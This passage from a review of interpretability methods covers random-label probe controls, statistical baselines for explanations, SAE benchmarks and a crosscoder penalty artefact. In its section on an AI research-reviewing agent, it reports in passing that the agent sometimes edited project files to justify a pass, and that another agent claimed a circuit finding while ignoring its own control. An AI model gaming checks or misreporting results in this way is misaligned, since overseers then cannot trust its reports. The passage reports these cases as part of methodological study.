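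For the control, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as it was in the real data. If "cat" was assigned the tag for a past-tense verb, it had that tag in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

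| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes did equally well on the real tags, but the largest one could learn almost any tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The control also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

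This explanation points to a weakness of the control, since it means the score on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its own prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed an alternative that counts a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so a property scores well if a simple probe can extract it.

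Researchers still use random labels in 2026, and some have adapted them to new problems. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes on a two-answer task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat this control. Barez and colleagues list control tasks first in their standards for probing research.

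### Why researchers had to propose random controls again

Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their approach applied to any explanation method, but Heap and colleagues didn't draw attention to how well SAEs score on random transformers until 2025. That year, according to Barez and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a simple algorithm. If the matching is complicated enough, even a random network appears to implement the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang had warned of much the same problem with large probes in 2019.

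Part of the reason is technical. An SAE learns without labels, so there are none to shuffle, and comparing two SAEs is harder than comparing two maps of the same image. A researcher has to decide whether to randomise the model or the SAE, and needs a score for comparing the results.

The other part of the explanation is probably that controls spread with a method rather than across the field. The later uses described above involve new saliency maps and new probes, whose developers would have read the earlier papers and expected reviewers to know them. Newcomers who learned mechanistic interpretability from recent tutorials may never have seen those papers. However, this explanation rests on only a few examples.

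### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for applying one statistical approach to every method, instead of adding controls case by case. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard brain-imaging analysis found responses in its brain because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper also reports a similar result with a copy of the language model BERT whose weights were random. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

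Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. It is less likely to remove the probe's result, because a random model's activations carry some information about the words in a review. The right baseline for a probe on a trained model is therefore the same probe on a random model, rather than chance accuracy.

In the framework that the researchers propose, an explanation is a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network. For a circuit, one question could be what the network would answer if someone disabled a certain component. The error of an explanation e is

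L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher must state which questions count, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how D works. If even the best allowed explanation has a large error, that kind of explanation does not suit the network. If several incompatible explanations have the same low error, as the circuits with 28 and 10 connections roughly did, the researcher should report all of them and not pick one. The error is also only an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so it needs a measure of uncertainty.

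The researcher then compares the result with stated alternatives. A network with the same design but random weights shows whether the finding depends on training. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether it depends on what that block learned. A random rotation of the activations preserves the distances between them but mixes the individual neurons, so it can test a claim about particular neurons. As in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning comparisons, the number of random versions limits how small the p-value can be, but 20 versions lower the minimum to 1/21, or about 0.048, and many of these controls need no retraining.

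The researchers call a comparison with a random network a low bar. When they applied it to probes, it removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Beating a random network shows that training mattered, but a wrong explanation of the trained network could also beat it. The framework also can't stop researchers from choosing questions that suit their favourite explanation, although it requires them to disclose the choice. It exempts exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses, which makes up a good deal of interpretability research.

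### Shared benchmarks

In 2025, interpretability also gained shared benchmarks, which could provide some of the agreed scores the field had lacked. *SAEBench* (2025) runs eight kinds of evaluation on an SAE.

| Evaluation | What a good SAE should do |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | Reconstruct activations accurately with few active features |
| Automated interpretability | Have features that a language model can describe |
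| Sparse probing | Let a classifier recognise a concept from very few features |
| Feature absorption | Keep a general feature active even when a more specific one applies |
| Unlearning | Let researchers remove chosen knowledge without harming the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal | Let researchers stop a classifier from using a misleading clue, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Let researchers disrupt one concept without disrupting others |
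| RAVEL | Let researchers change one fact about a subject but not its other facts |

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers more than SAEs. Barez and colleagues describe it as a set of standard tasks for judging circuits and causal variables. A causal variable is a quantity the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the digit carried in an addition. To check whether a method has found one, researchers can copy the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

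Different circuits can preserve a model's answers equally well, so a high score on either benchmark does not show that an explanation is the only good one. It also does not show that the SAE found the model's own features, because partly random SAEs came fairly close to trained ones on three of the eight evaluations in *SAEBench* (interpretability, sparse probing and fact editing).

### A correction that took about six months

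Companies turn a base language model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a kind of SAE that can compare the two versions. It learns one dictionary for both, but each feature j has two directions, d_j^base and d_j^chat, for reconstructing the activations of the base and chat models. If d_j^base is near zero in length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, and researchers could conclude that fine-tuning created it.

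Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that some of these features were artefacts of the training loss. Besides the reconstruction errors for the two models, the original loss includes the penalty

λ × sum over features of f_j × (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

where f_j is how active feature j is, the double bars mean length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

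This penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and λ is 0.5. If the concept's true strength in a model is c and the feature contributes u, the loss for that model is (c − u)² + 0.5u. The loss is lowest at u = c − 0.25, or at u = 0 if c is less than 0.25. The feature therefore contributes 0.75 in the chat model and exactly zero in the base model, so the concept looks new to the chat model even though the base model already had it.

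The penalty can also split a concept that both models share. If the concept is equally strong in each, one shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds 2λ to the loss. Two separate features, one for each model, add λ each, for the same total. The crosscoder may learn the separate features, and a researcher would then find a "chat-only" feature for a concept both models represent.

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks features by f_j × (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) and keeps only the largest across a batch of text. Shrinking a weak direction towards zero no longer lowers the loss. Splitting a concept across two features also becomes wasteful, because it takes up two of the limited places.

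The correction to Lindsey and colleagues' October 2024 note appeared in April 2025, about six months later, whereas the flawed 2016 baselines in metric learning misled researchers for about three years before the audits. The error in the note was easier to catch partly because Lindsey and colleagues had labelled their work preliminary and another group had released training code with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also noticed that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings, which was another sign of trouble. But the replication used the same type of penalty, so it could have reproduced the artefact, and researchers had to examine the loss itself to find the problem.

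Other corrections took longer. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) recount in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a well-known 2023 paper described a circuit in GPT-2 after copying activations between prompts. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that copying activations along a chosen direction can change a model's answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Early SAE papers from 2023 treated features as basic units, but in 2025 Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

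### What happens when someone runs the code

Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by applying a checklist to each project. The checklist covers whether the code runs, whether a second agent gets the same results, and whether the conclusions follow. The overall failure rate of more than 90% combines human-written and agent-generated work, but some results are available separately.

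| | Human-written | Agents repeating known work | Agents on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average pass rate on the checks | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Projects without adequate measures of uncertainty | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The average pass rates are similar, but the difference on uncertainty is large. Four failures in ten is still compatible with a true failure rate from about 12% to 74%. Bai and colleagues also did not choose the human-written projects at random. Their sample included several well-known papers, so less prominent work could be worse.

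The faults also differed in seriousness. In one human-written project, on how models keep track of what characters in a story believe, a damaged notebook file would not open. An agent studying unanswerable questions made a much worse error. It claimed to have found an important circuit, ignoring the result of its own, correctly chosen control, in which disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components.

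The reviewing agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues did not let it run code, its agreement with the humans fell from over 80% to about 45%. But in early tests, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Its test of whether a finding generalises was lenient, since it required only one successful example in another model.

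### Proposals for claims that can fail

Several groups proposed stricter standards in 2026. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of their examples is a neuron that is active when a translation model chooses the masculine Spanish word for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is male, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender, and only a profession neuron would suggest that the model infers gender from a job. Testing the neuron on sentences about men with other jobs could refute the profession interpretation.

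*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, sets numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that falls below its threshold has failed, and the researchers cannot quietly weaken it. They credit this rule with exposing a problem in attribution patching, a fast way to estimate which components matter. Near the end of training, the method's estimates tended to run opposite to the effects the researchers measured directly.

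Lin and Liu want researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. None of the ten prominent papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included what Lin and Liu counted as a test that could falsify the claim, though three had a partial version. They chose the papers deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the field. Reviewers also found no such section in a follow-up on 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which would not show whether a paper lacked one. A paper can also make a sound causal argument without a separate section on its assumptions.

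Other proposals are broader. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that the field would keep revising together, and for labelling claims "largely uncertain" if they do not meet minimum standards. Barez and colleagues propose comparing each method with random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, repeating it with several seeds, and reporting poor scores as well as good ones. They acknowledge that the full protocol may require too many resources for large studies and that its passing thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary.

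### Which controls are routine?

Nobody has counted how often interpretability papers use most of these controls. The closest evidence comes from *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, for which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 617 papers on explaining models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% presented new methods. In 56%, the researchers claimed to have tested whether their explanations matched the model's behaviour, but Moshkovitz and colleagues did not record whether those tests included a random control.

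Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Thirteen relied on sanity checks of some kind, and eight either did not check whether an explanation matched the model or assumed that it did. When choosing a method, 18 considered how easy it was to use and only 10 considered whether rigorous research supported it. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer.

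| Control | Use so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights for saliency maps | Well known, but optional | Little computing |
| Random labels for probes | A recognised standard among specialists | Little computing |
| Measures of uncertainty | Six of ten human-written projects | Often little computing |
| Random models or partly random SAEs | Proposed again in 2025 and 2026, uptake unknown | Training extra SAEs |
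| Several trained copies of the model | Rare | A great deal of computing |
| Thresholds set in advance | Isolated examples | The claim may fail |

None of these controls is clearly routine across the field. As in machine learning, the control that requires the most work is rare, and two that require little have lasted. The work required doesn't fully explain which controls researchers adopt, however. They can often estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already collected, yet four of the ten human-written projects lacked adequate measures of uncertainty. Machine learning researchers also neglected some easy corrections.

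Incentives may explain part of the difference. In the recent examples above, the new saliency maps and probes all passed their random controls, so the controls made the papers more persuasive. Researchers whose method fails such a test may leave the test out or drop the project, and then readers see mostly successes. Shared software could make omissions harder to hide. If a benchmark automatically scored a partly random SAE beside every trained one, its users would get the control without extra work.
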